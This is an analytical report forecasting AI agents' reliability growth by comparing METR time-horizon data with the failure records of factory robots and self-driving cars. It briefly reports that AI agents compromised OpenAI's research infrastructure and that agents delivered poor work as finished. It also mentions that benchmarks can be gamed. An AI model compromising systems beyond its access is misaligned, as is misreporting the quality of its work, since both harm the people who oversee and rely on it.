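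Expansion brings more such cases. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities that keep meeting situations they are not prepared for. Average reliability can therefore stay flat even as the software improves on every familiar street. Suppose a fleet needs help 4 times per 1,000 miles in familiar areas and 10 times in new ones. If both rates fall by a quarter while the new areas' share of the driving grows from 10% to 45%, the fleet's average rises slightly, from 4.6 to 5.0.

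### Tesla beside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts driving and software on one scale. For Tesla's driver-assistance software, METR took the average distance between disengagements from a website that gathers owners' reports, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted them into time at 30 and 60 miles an hour. It then multiplied by ln 2, since with a constant failure rate

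50% horizon = MTBF × ln 2

Software that needs correcting every 100 minutes has a horizon of 69 minutes. Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, close to Waymo's 19 months between 2016 and 2020. Horizons on software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months.

METR had less data in the other domains than in its own tests. For benchmarks with only an overall score, it assumed a slope β of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. It describes individual results as fairly noisy. The Tesla data are also biased, because owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR also thinks Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla.

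A more basic difficulty is that much of an hour of driving consists of short, separate problems, which METR wouldn't add up into an hour-long task when measuring software work. The driving horizon is an MTBF expressed in other units.

It is fairer to compare how fast failures fall on a task of fixed length. METR scales β here so that the odds of failure grow by a factor of e^β each time a task doubles in length. Doubling the horizon cuts the odds of failure on a given task by the same factor, about 1.8 when β is 0.6, so halving the odds takes ln 2/0.6, or about 1.2, doublings. With a four-month doubling time for software, the odds of failure on a given task halve about every 4.6 months. Tesla's failures took 20 months to halve. The conversion therefore closes only a little of the gap, and driving still improves more than four times more slowly than software.

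The comparison also shows that low reliability need not mean slow improvement. Agents that operated a computer through its screen or web pages had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software and reasoning, yet they improved at similar rates. On one such benchmark, more than three-quarters of the sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. These agents improved quickly even though they could often plan the work but not carry it out, a problem one might have expected only of robots.

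For robot manipulation, METR used RLBench and took the lengths of the demonstrations for 18 tasks as human times. It still wanted success rates for individual tasks, to check whether longer tasks are harder for the models. Until someone has checked this, a doubling time from RLBench would mean little.

### Learned models in factories and warehouses

Newer robots choose their movements using models trained on examples, while older ones replay a program. This should help newer robots handle parts that arrive in slightly different positions, one of the things that stopped Jones's lines.

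Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, had its robots load sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant for about eleven months. In November 2025, Figure reported that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running, and that the forearm was the component that failed most often. Its goal was zero interventions per shift, but that isn't evidence of how often people intervened. Even if nobody had intervened in 1,250 hours, that would support a claim of only about 417 hours between interventions, under the rule that a test must last three times the claimed interval. For comparison, the Unimate's maker claimed 400 hours between failures in 1975.

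*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind's November 2026 announcement, reports a trial at Mercedes-Benz in which a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a general-purpose machine, but it means one failure in 25 attempts. If an attempt took 30 seconds, the robot would fail every 12 or 13 minutes. To reach 99.9% success, the failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 40, which is 5.3 halvings. That would take nearly nine years at Tesla's pace, or about two years at the software pace of 4.6 months per halving.

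Neither trial has a second measurement, so neither gives a doubling time. Combining the two trials to get one would be a mistake, because Figure's robots and Google DeepMind's did different jobs in different plants, and running hours and a success rate measure different things.

Warehouse picking ought to offer better data, since robots there handle large numbers of changing items. Some suppliers, such as Plus One Robotics, have remote workers who help when the software can't determine how to grasp something. A robot that makes 600 picks an hour and needs ten seconds of help with 1% of them would need help every ten minutes on average, but would still be available 98% of the time. One person could in principle assist dozens of such robots remotely. The same robot might not be worth having if somebody had to walk over each time.

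The growth of such fleets is therefore poor evidence of reliability. One supplier's rate of help requests per thousand picks, tracked over time on a similar mix of goods, would be much better evidence, but suppliers have little reason to publish it.

### Are these cases slow because mistakes are dangerous?

Slow progress is more likely due to how long developers take to find a failure, fix it and check the fix than to novelty or hardware alone. They can run a coding agent on a thousand tasks in parallel and have a computer mark the results. A test car with one disengagement every 19,234 miles would need about 640 hours at 30 miles an hour to produce a single failure. Novelty by itself doesn't seem to slow progress, since software agents also face new tasks and their horizons double in months. Hardware is only part of the explanation, since broken parts do little to explain why a car drives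 into a construction zone.

This explanation fits test cars better than Waymo's current service, which can learn from more than 12,000 remote-assistance stops a week in California alone. Waymo may be using its improvements to drive on harder roads instead of to reduce stops, or it may have little reason to reduce stops that take a few seconds of a remote agent's time.

One objection to using self-driving as the comparison is that it is a famous disappointment in a field where mistakes can kill. Safety does slow progress. Test drivers take over early, regulators can halt a service, and Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. Most errors by a coding agent do little damage and can be undone, so a doubling time taken from cars is probably too long for that kind of work.

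But test drivers' caution affects the level of an intervention rate more than its trend. If drivers always take over twice as often as they need to, every figure for distance between interventions is half what it would otherwise be, and the doubling time is unchanged. Caution distorts the trend only if it changes, as it may when a company moves to a new city or comes under investigation.

Selection can also bias the comparison in the other direction. METR acknowledges that researchers may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, and that benchmark tasks are easier to train on than real work. Tesla's record was the only one in METR's comparison that didn't come from a benchmark, so the gap between tests and real use could explain some of the difference. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because agents' time horizons on real research tasks at OpenAI still doubled about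 every five months, by a rough estimate.

The objection is therefore strongest for work where errors do little harm and are easy to detect. An agent that moves money, changes a live database or gives medical advice is more like the car, because its developers can't let it fail thousands of times in real use to learn what it does wrong.

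## What forecast for AI agents follows from the robot record?

Based on the robot record alone, we would expect AI agents to take almost two decades to go from completing half of week-long tasks without help to completing 99% of them. Adding evidence from AI agents shortens the forecast to about four years, with a 90% range of roughly one and a half to ten years. Both forecasts depend on several choices, some of which affect them more than the robot data does.

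### Defining the event and the target

The event to forecast for AI agents is a human intervention, because an agent has no parts to break, but the forecast has to define which interventions count. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a 2026 post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, lists three groups of people who step in when a Waymo car needs help: customer agents take reports of trouble, remote staff send the car commands, and gig workers close doors that passengers have left open. Leaving out any of these groups would make the cars look more independent than they are. The forecast below counts every correction, answer or password that a person must supply for an agent's task to succeed. It excludes approvals that a user could switch off.

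This choice rules out most of the factory data. The six-year doubling time for factory arms is based on part failures. The only comparison for interventions on robot lines is between Jones's figure of 50 minutes between stops in 1983 and Sickler's figure of 87 minutes in 2019. If both are right, the interval takes 45 years to double. Sickler's figure is too poorly documented to base a forecast on, but it suggests that a six-year doubling time is optimistic for interventions.

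The unit of task length is human expert time, as in METR's tests, and the target is 99% success on 40-hour tasks. If the hazard is constant, a success rate of P on such tasks corresponds to

human hours of work per intervention = 40 / −ln P

At 50% success, an agent needs a person once every 58 hours of human work. At 99%, it needs one every 3,980 hours, or about two working years. Going from 50% to 99% therefore requires a 69-fold drop in the hazard, or 6.1 halvings. Ord's general rule is that the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at q. The 69-fold figure assumes a constant hazard, and Zhao showed that horizon curves cannot establish the shape of the hazard. Under METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, 99% success is 11 doublings away.

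The starting level for well-specified software tasks is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the working week that Faisal reports from METR's November update. On real research tasks at OpenAI, the estimated horizon was only 2.4 hours in October, and starting from there would add another four doublings. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reports a gap between kinds of work, with 79% success on training-run checks and 25% on complex inference code. If the hazard is constant and the tasks are equally long, that gap amounts to 2.6 doublings. An agent that improved as fast as METR's latest results suggest would close it in nine months, while one that improved like a factory arm would need over 15 years.

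### Brooks's law

Two well-known roboticists have drawn on their experience to make explicit claims about how fast reliability improves. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* proposes, as its third law, that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. Brooks adds: "Every 10 more years gets another 9 in reliability." The law was public by September 2024, when the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2024) discussed it.

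Brooks's main reason is that graduate students help a robot through its task in a laboratory demonstration, while a customer expects it to work without the people who built it. Objects are never exactly where they were last time, and people behave unpredictably. Learning where a method fails takes years of use, and redesigning the product to prevent those failures takes many more. Brooks has rarely seen a technology reach a robot that customers use within ten years of its first demonstration.

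A nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, or 3.3 halvings, so one nine per decade means a doubling time of three years:

10 years × ln 2 / ln 10 = 3.0 years

That is about twice as fast as factory arms, which at six years per doubling gain a nine every twenty years.

However, the three-year rate applies only after a robot reaches 99.9%, and the target for agents is below that. The law implies faster progress in the first decade. Going from a demonstration that succeeds half the time to 99.9% takes 9.4 halvings of the hazard. If they fit into ten years, each takes about 13 months, and going from 50% to 99% takes six and a half years instead of 18. This is the fastest reading of the law, because Brooks writes "10+ years". He also includes the time it takes to make the technology cheap, which has little to do with reliability.

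The law is based on one expert's experience rather than a dataset, and it is about robots. Brooks notes that programs run consistently on the computer itself and tend to fail where they interact with something outside it, such as a person or a network connection. By that reasoning, an agent that edits code in a closed test environment should improve faster than his law predicts, while one that negotiates with suppliers by email might improve at closer to the predicted rate.

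### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines". He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work.

His evidence was mostly personal. Around 2014 he took a Waymo ride that seemed perfect and concluded that self-driving was close, but a decade later he still did not consider it finished. Each gain in reliability had exposed more situations that engineers had to handle. He thought the same would apply wherever mistakes have serious consequences, including in software that handles people's private data.

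Events at OpenAI support his view of how much harm software failures can do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July 2026 the company shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. An error that stops a laboratory's training runs is much more like a car crash than a failed unit test.

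Patel objected that self-driving engineers had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which today's AI models already have. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because the models still make many mistakes. But he agreed with Patel that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car, and added that work in "bits" is a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world. He is therefore less pessimistic about agents than the phrase "march of nines" suggests on its own.

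Karpathy estimated that Tesla had gone through two or three nines of reliability in his five years there. Reliability would then have doubled every six to nine months, much faster than the 20 months METR calculated from owners' reports. At METR's rate, reliability would improve eightfold in five years, slightly less than one nine. Karpathy said he didn't know the exact number, and he may have been thinking of individual driving skills, so his estimate is a poor basis for a growth rate.

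His claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is more useful, but each nine takes the same amount of time only if people do the same amount of work every year. If the first nine takes two years and effort on reliability doubles annually, the second takes about ten months and the third about six. Effort on AI agents may well be growing like this, because agents now do part of the work. OpenAI reports that its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, though it expects overall progress to be slower than those measures suggest.

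Each nine of reliability could also take more work than the last, because the remaining faults are rarer and harder to find. Under Duane's law with a slope of 0.45, total operating hours must grow about 170-fold for each added nine. To match Brooks's steady nine per decade, they would have to grow by two-thirds every year. If a fleet stopped growing, each nine would take far longer than the last.

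### One target at eight rates

The table shows how long it would take to go from 50% to 99% success on 40-hour tasks at different rates of improvement. Every row assumes a constant hazard and starts from the same level.

| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Years to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arms, makers' MTBFs | 6 years | 37 |
| Brooks's law, after 99.9% | 3 years | 18 |
| Self-driving test cars | 20 months | 10 |
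| AI models answering without written reasoning | 12 months | 6 |
| Karpathy's recollection of Tesla | 6–9 months | 3–5 |
| METR, all models since 2019 (January 2026 estimate) | 196 days | 3.3 |
| WeirdML | 4.8 months | 2.4 |
| METR's latest pace | 3.6 months | 1.8 |

Two of these rates come from AI tests other than METR's. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer questions from 43 benchmarks without writing out their reasoning first. The 50% horizon was only about three minutes for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, and had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Answering questions this way is a narrower ability than working as an agent, but the result shows that the same models can improve at very different rates on different tests.

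*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the 95% interval for the doubling time is 3.8 to 5.8 months. METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The two estimates for that model differ by a factor of three, but the growth rates are fairly close, which is a good reason to trust the growth rate more than the level.

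The length of the wait depends more on the growth rate than on the starting level or the hazard curve. The slowest growth rate gives a wait twenty times as long as the fastest. Starting from OpenAI's 2.4 hours instead of METR's 40 multiplies the wait by 1.7, and using METR's hazard curve with a slope of 0.6 multiplies it by 1.8.

### What if agents learn from hours of use?

In the same interview, Patel said that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, but a coding agent writes code constantly and would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner. If agents improve because developers see and fix their failures, forecasters should measure progress in operating hours rather than calendar time.

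The slope *a* in Duane's law gives the total running time needed for a 69-fold improvement:

growth in total hours = 69^(1/a)

If agents follow the robots' slope of 0.4 to 0.5, total agent hours must grow 5,000-fold to 40,000-fold. This would take 3.7 to 4.6 years if hours grow tenfold a year.

Tenfold growth is an assumption, because nobody publishes the total running time of the world's agents. The available figures come from small, enthusiastic groups of users. Long Yue's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's September data, describes a 124-fold rise since December 2025 in the text that agents produced for the median employee in OpenAI's research department.

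If running time grew as fast as that output, agent hours would increase more than a hundredfold in a year, a rate no department could sustain for long. The world's computing capacity grows more slowly. Patel expected it to increase tenfold in a year or two and perhaps more than a hundredfold by the end of the decade. For agent hours to rise 5,000-fold in under four years, agents would have to use much less computing power per hour or take capacity from other uses. If total hours grew only threefold a year, the same improvement would take eight to ten years.

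This clock has the advantage that its slope, which NIST puts between 0.3 and 0.6, comes from many reliability programmes for different kinds of equipment, not just robots. The calendar-year doubling times in the robot record come from only a few technologies. With hours growing tenfold a year, the wait is three to six years across NIST's range.

But an hour of use improves an agent only if somebody notices a failure and the developer learns of it. A developer learns little more from a thousand copies making the same mistake on the same day than from one. Agents also improve for reasons unrelated to use, such as larger training runs and new training methods. METR's horizons have lately been growing about tenfold a year. At a slope of 0.45, total agent hours would have to grow 170-fold a year to explain that. Operating hours are therefore probably not the main cause of recent progress, though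 they could become more important as agents approach 99% and the remaining failures become too rare to find without heavy use.

### Why one history is not enough

Factory arms alone give a forecaster a doubling time of six years but no estimate of how far the next technology's might be from it. The range of four to ten years around that figure reflects uncertainty in measuring the arms, not how much technologies differ. A forecaster who says there is an 80% chance that agents' doubling time will fall within that range can't know whether the 80% is calibrated without comparing similar forecasts with what happened to other technologies.

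In 2015, a forecaster who had only the factory robot record would have expected the distance between disengagements of Waymo's self-driving cars to grow 1.8-fold in five years, but it grew 24-fold. A forecast range based only on industrial robots is therefore much too narrow, though one miss doesn't make them useless as a guide.

Pooling treats each technology as a draw from a wider population. Because growth rates differ by multiples, the best average uses the logarithms of the doubling times. In the robot record, the doubling time was 72 months for factory arms and 20 months for self-driving cars. Waymo and Tesla count as one technology because both were solving the same problem in the same years. Brooks's law gives a third doubling time, 36 months, if one accepts an expert's summary as a case. The geometric mean of the three is 37 months, and the typical difference from it is a factor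 of 1.9.

If m is the mean of the logarithms, s their standard deviation and n the number of cases, a 95% range for the next technology is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is a multiplier that allows for having few cases. With three cases t is 4.3, and the range runs from about seven weeks to 75 years. With two cases, arms and cars, t is 12.7 and the range extends by a factor of more than a million in each direction. With one case there is no s to calculate.

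So the robot record is compatible with almost any growth rate for agents, although rates near the centre of the range are more likely than those at the ends. By the same calculation, a new technology would have only about a 4% chance of doubling every 3.6 months or faster, so METR's latest pace is surprising given the robot record but not close to impossible.

More cases would narrow the range quickly. Ten technologies with the same spread would give a 95% range of about 8 months to 14 years. Aircraft engines, telephone exchanges and speech recognition would be good candidates if each has a long failure record with a stable definition of failure. A forecaster should choose the technologies before calculating their growth rates, to avoid selecting for a convenient answer. The pool should also include technologies that companies abandoned, because using only complete records would make the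 forecast too optimistic. Cruise's disengagement record stopped when General Motors closed its robotaxi business, and early users who gave up on robots left no later MTBFs.

Cars resemble AI agents more closely than welding arms do, so they could be given more weight. Counting cars twice and the other two cases once moves the central estimate from 37 months to 32. With only three cases, the choice of weights matters much less than the spread between the cases.

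### Combining the prior with direct evidence

Bayes' rule determines how far a forecaster should move from the prior given new evidence about agents. In the simplest version, the prior and the evidence are both bell curves on a logarithmic scale, each weighted in proportion to 1 divided by its squared standard deviation. The numbers below are this report's own example, and other forecasters could reasonably choose different ones.

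The prior for the doubling time is centered on 37 months with a standard deviation of a factor of four, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 9 months and 12 years. This is wider than the spread among the three cases because there are so few of them. The prior also reproduces the probability of about 4% for METR's latest pace.

The estimate from the direct evidence is five months, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. METR's tests give 3.6 months and WeirdML gives 4.8. On OpenAI's research tasks, the constant hazard used here gives seven or eight months, while METR's curve gives about five.

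A factor of two is reasonable because the forecast has to extend the trend to a success rate that nobody has measured. ErnestScribbler found that errors in human completion times barely affect METR's doubling time, but that finding concerns only the measurement of past growth. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207, which suggests that horizons at different success rates grow at similar speeds. Their data were too limited to measure horizons at 95% with confidence, let alone 99%. The measured growth rate also depends on the period. In January 2026 METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 but 196 days over the whole record, so a return to the long-run pace would by itself lengthen the forecast time by about half.

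Since the logarithm of four is twice the logarithm of two, the direct evidence gets four times the weight of the prior, or 80% against 20%. The combined doubling time is

37^0.2 × 5^0.8 = 7.5 months

with a 90% range of 2.7 to 21 months. For 6.1 doublings, that gives 3.8 years. Counting from December 2026, agents would complete 99% of well-specified 40-hour software tasks without help by about autumn 2030, with a 90% range from spring 2028 to the middle of 2037. Starting from OpenAI's 2.4-hour horizon, the central estimate moves to early 2033.

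The result depends heavily on how far the forecaster trusts the direct evidence.

| Standard deviation of direct evidence | Weight on robots | Doubling time | Years to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 8% | 5.9 months | 3.0 |
| Factor of 2 | 20% | 7.5 months | 3.8 |
| Factor of 4 | 50% | 14 months | 6.9 |
| Direct evidence ignored | 100% | 37 months | 19 |

Changes to the robot data affect the forecast much less. Replacing the arms' six years with the 45 years that Sickler's figure implies would lengthen the 3.8 years by about 14%. Using the faster first decade of Brooks's law would shorten it by 7%. Measuring agents at high success rates would therefore improve the forecast more than refining the robot data.

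People can also test the forecast well before 2030. A doubling time of 7.5 months cuts the hazard to a third in twelve months. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours without intervention in October 2026. If the mix of tasks stays the same, the share should reach about 71% by October 2027, with a 90% range of 50% to 95%. At the factory-arm rate, it would reach only 39%. A share still near 40% on comparable tasks would count strongly against the forecast. A share somewhat below 71% would not, because researchers will probably delegate harder tasks as the agents improve.

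## How well would that forecast have done so far?

A forecaster who assumed in March 2023 that AI agents would improve as fast as factory robots would have expected a 50% time horizon of about six minutes by November 2026. METR measured a horizon of about a working week, nearly 400 times as long. A robot-based forecast of how fast failures would fall on tasks of a fixed length would have been closer, but still much too slow. The robot record is a better guide to questions other than speed, such as whether agents would still need people nearby.

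### From GPT-4 to November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In January 2026 METR estimated its 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.9. METR's older set of tasks had given 5.4. The backtest below starts from a round 4 minutes and runs for 44 months:

forecast = 4 minutes × 2^(44 / doubling time in months)

The last column compares each forecast with 40 hours, the working week that Faisal reports from METR's November update.

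| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Too short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arms | 6 years | 6 minutes | 390 |
| Arms, cars and Brooks's law pooled | 37 months | 9 minutes | 260 |
| Brooks's law | 3 years | 9 minutes | 260 |
| Self-driving test cars | 20 months | 18 minutes | 130 |
| Robot prior combined with evidence on agents | 7.5 months | 3.9 hours | 10 |
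| METR's original trend | 7 months | 5.2 hours | 8 |

The horizon actually grew about 600-fold, doubling every 4.8 months. Uncertainty about GPT-4's horizon makes little difference. If it was 6.9 minutes, the factory-arm forecast rises to 10.5 minutes, which is still 230 times too short.

Using METR's seven-month trend involves some hindsight, because nobody had measured a time horizon in 2023. But models released by then already fit the trend. METR later measured GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds, and growth from two seconds to four minutes in 49 months is one doubling every seven months. The trend then proved too slow because progress sped up. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR's January estimate of the doubling time for models released since the start of 2024 was 89 days.

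The robot prior's range gave about a 7% chance to a doubling time of 4.8 months or less, so the outcome was surprising but not absurd. A forecaster who relied on factory arms alone would have predicted a doubling time of four to ten years, which was far too slow. That forecaster could have seen the error by February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour. The horizon had doubled almost four times in under two years, while even a four-year doubling time allowed for only half a doubling.

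### Forecasters who used the AI trend

In January 2026, Cotra estimated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her middle guess to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. The result of 40 hours was 1.7 times that guess and matched the upper figure to which she had given a 20% chance.

In March, after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, she changed her guess to over 100 hours. So far the new guess looks worse than the forecast it replaced. It is 2.5 times the November figure and about twice the 52 hours that METR's latest pace would give by 31 December. This comparison is provisional because METR's new tasks differ from those she had in mind and the newest models may do better. She also doubted that horizons of several weeks would mean much, since people can usually split long projects into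 shorter tasks.

Other forecasters were too cautious. The play-money prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* covered models released by the end of August. In December 2025 its traders' middle estimate was around 9 hours, and they gave a 15% chance to 16 hours or more. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, probably had a horizon of at least 16 hours. In an informal poll in late 2025, about a dozen METR employees gave an average probability of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026.

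Even forecasts based on METR's own data depended on which years were extrapolated. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes in December 2025, the trend since 2019 gives 17 hours for November 2026, the trend since 2023 gives 32, and the trend since 2024 gives 73. The pooled robot rate gives under 7. Over those eleven months, the AI trends were off by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 and the robot rate by a factor of six.

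Forecasts score very differently on real work than on tests. The clearest case is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025. Naam calculates that at 80% success its horizons are 111 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times those in Google's. His extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times those in the same data, so the scenario was only about three times above METR's trend, and most of its error comes from the difference between tests and jobs.

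The robot forecast also looks less bad on this measure. OpenAI's agents had an estimated 50% horizon of 2.4 hours on research tasks in October, which is 24 times the factory-arm forecast of six minutes. That comparison makes the forecast look better than it should, because GPT-4's horizon on such work in 2023 would probably have been less than four minutes.

### Failures on tasks of a fixed length

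One fair objection is that all these scores compare robots' dependability on one job, measured by mean time between failures (MTBF), with the difficulty of the jobs an agent can do. Robot makers spent forty years making the same weld more dependable. Their record would look different if they had been judged on how much harder a job each new robot could attempt.

An agent's time horizon and its reliability do overlap. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that METR attributes the growth in horizons mainly to better reliability and error recovery, and less to reasoning or tool use alone. But a longer horizon doesn't show how much more reliable agents have become on any given task.

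To find out, one can fix the length of the task and follow the failures. METR publishes horizons at both 50% and 80% success, and together they determine the slope β of its curve for each model:

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

With β known, the curve gives the share of tasks of any given length that a model fails. The last column below shows that share for one-hour tasks, calculated for this report. The horizons come from METR's enlarged task set, which gives GPT-5 and o3 longer horizons than the original set did.

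| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | One-hour tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 50% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 24 minutes | 35% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 42 minutes | 24% |
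| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 19% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | 9–12% |

Between o3 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew sixfold, but the share of one-hour tasks that failed fell by slightly less than half. Reliability improved more slowly than ability over those ten months, as someone defending the robot baseline would expect. With the next model, Mythos Preview, reliability caught up much of the way.

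If an agent does one-hour tasks all day, the closest thing to an MTBF is the number of tasks per failure. That number was 1.1 for GPT-4 and 8 to 11 for Mythos Preview. It doubled about every 12 months, much more slowly than horizons, which doubled every 4.8 months.

However, this measure understates the progress of early models, because an agent that fails nine tasks in ten can improve a great deal before its failure rate halves. Factory robots never started from such a high failure rate. The hazard per task, −ln(success rate), avoids this problem because it has no upper limit, and it nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare.

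OpenAI's internal data allow the same test on real jobs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of tasks agents completed without intervention in March and October, for two ranges of task length. Here, a task counts as a failure if the agent needed help or did not finish.

| Evidence | Period | Failure rate halves every | Hazard halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
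| METR, one-hour tasks | March 2023 to April 2026 | 12 months | 8 months |
| OpenAI, tasks of 2–4 hours | March to October 2026 | 14 months | 8 months |
| OpenAI, tasks of 4–8 hours | March to October 2026 | 17 months | 7 months |

Agents therefore still improved faster than factory arms, but the gap is smaller on tasks of a fixed length. Agents improved 15 times as fast when measured by horizons. On fixed-length tasks, they improved four to six times as fast by failure rate, or nine to ten times as fast by hazard. Self-driving test cars, whose distance between disengagements doubled every 13 to 20 months, improved about as fast as agents did by failure rate.

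The hazard's halving time of seven or eight months is also close to the 7.5 months in the combined forecast. That forecast looked ten times too low when scored on horizons, but its target was 99% success on tasks of a fixed length, and its rate has been about right on this kind of measure. The OpenAI figures aren't an independent check, because they were part of the evidence behind the forecast. METR's one-hour tasks are a better check, though METR's data also went into the forecast.

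Each of these tests has weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks took between one and four hours, and that their topics are public. A company could train its models on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to, and its models would then improve faster on the fixed test than elsewhere. At OpenAI, the mix of tasks changed between March and October, which may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic's count of interventions in its employees' sessions fell faster, halving every 5.6 months in late 2025, but shorter sessions could explain part of that.

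The curve is also unreliable for very short tasks. It implies that o3, GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all failed 4% to 5% of four-minute tasks, which would mean almost no progress in ten months. This apparent plateau is probably an error in the curve, which also implies an 11% failure rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites METR's finding that the best models of that time almost always succeeded on tasks under about four minutes.

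### From demonstration to dependable use

The robot record also predicts a long wait between the first successful demonstration and work that needs no supervision. Under Brooks's law, the wait is ten years or more.

Agents have had a similar but shorter wait. In March 2023, GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks about half the time, and about two years later, in early 2025, the best models did them nearly always. "Nearly always" may still fall short of the 99.9% in Brooks's law, and four-minute tasks are very short. If agents took equally long to go from doing week-long tasks half the time to doing them nearly always, they would do them dependably by late 2028, near the early end of the forecast's range.

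Agents' results in real work also lag behind their results in tests. OpenAI's agents reached their 2.4-hour horizon on research tasks in October 2026. In METR's tests, models passed that level 14 to 18 months earlier, between April 2025, when o3 was at two hours, and August 2025, when GPT-5 was at three and a half. Naam's estimate of 12 minutes at 80% success gives a similar delay of 18 to 20 months, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 10 minutes in February 2025 and o3 reached 24 that April.

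METR (2025) found one reason for the delay when its staff reviewed code that agents had written for real software projects. Even code that passed every human-written test needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work before a project could accept it. The original maintainers had spent 1.3 hours on the same changes, so a third of the work remained after the agent's code had passed the tests. METR calls these estimates rough and subjective. Similarly, a robot that welds perfectly in the maker's workshop still has to fit the customer's production line.

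### Where the stops come from

On Jones's lines, nearly all stops had causes other than broken robot parts. If agents followed the same pattern, most of their stops would come from missing passwords, broken tools and unclear requests, and few would come from the model's own mistakes.

Some evidence fits the forecast. Missing access and unclear requests together accounted for a quarter of the reasons Claude Code stopped. A full set of METR's test runs should take roughly a day, but METR often has to restart because the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing. With setup and review, an evaluation usually takes one to two weeks. The surrounding software can also affect the score. When METR ran the same tasks on a different testing system, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, but only GPT-4o and o3, of the five models compared, showed a statistically significant difference.

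Yet agents' own errors clearly matter far more than broken parts did for robots. METR repairs its equipment and repeats the affected runs, but even Mythos Preview failed around a tenth of one-hour tasks by the estimate above. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes tests in which web agents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on short tasks, but less than 10% when the same task came within a longer history of interactions. They failed mainly because they lost track of their goal and repeated themselves, even though the information they needed was still available. A better connection to other systems would not have fixed that.

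The prediction is therefore about half right. An agent with fewer faults will still stop for outside reasons, as predicted, but the agent itself is the problem more often than predicted. Anthropic's categories are too broad to determine the exact share of stops from each cause.

### People still on duty

The forecast based on robot records has been most successful in predicting that people would still need to be involved. People at OpenAI still had to step in during most of their agents' successful long tasks, and they set research priorities and judged results. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but "led" means it did most of a task under human supervision.

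Each person does look after more machines than the workers in Jones's Factory A did. In October OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Some support work has also disappeared. OpenAI's teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failed experiments, and attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting. (Fortune (2026) writes that several teams have stopped holding these sessions, but OpenAI's own post says that one has.)

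Much of the remaining work is checking, whereas the electricians and fitters Jones saw mostly restarted machines that had stopped. Researchers at OpenAI complain of "AI slop", poor work that an agent has delivered as finished. On 6 October, the company released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.
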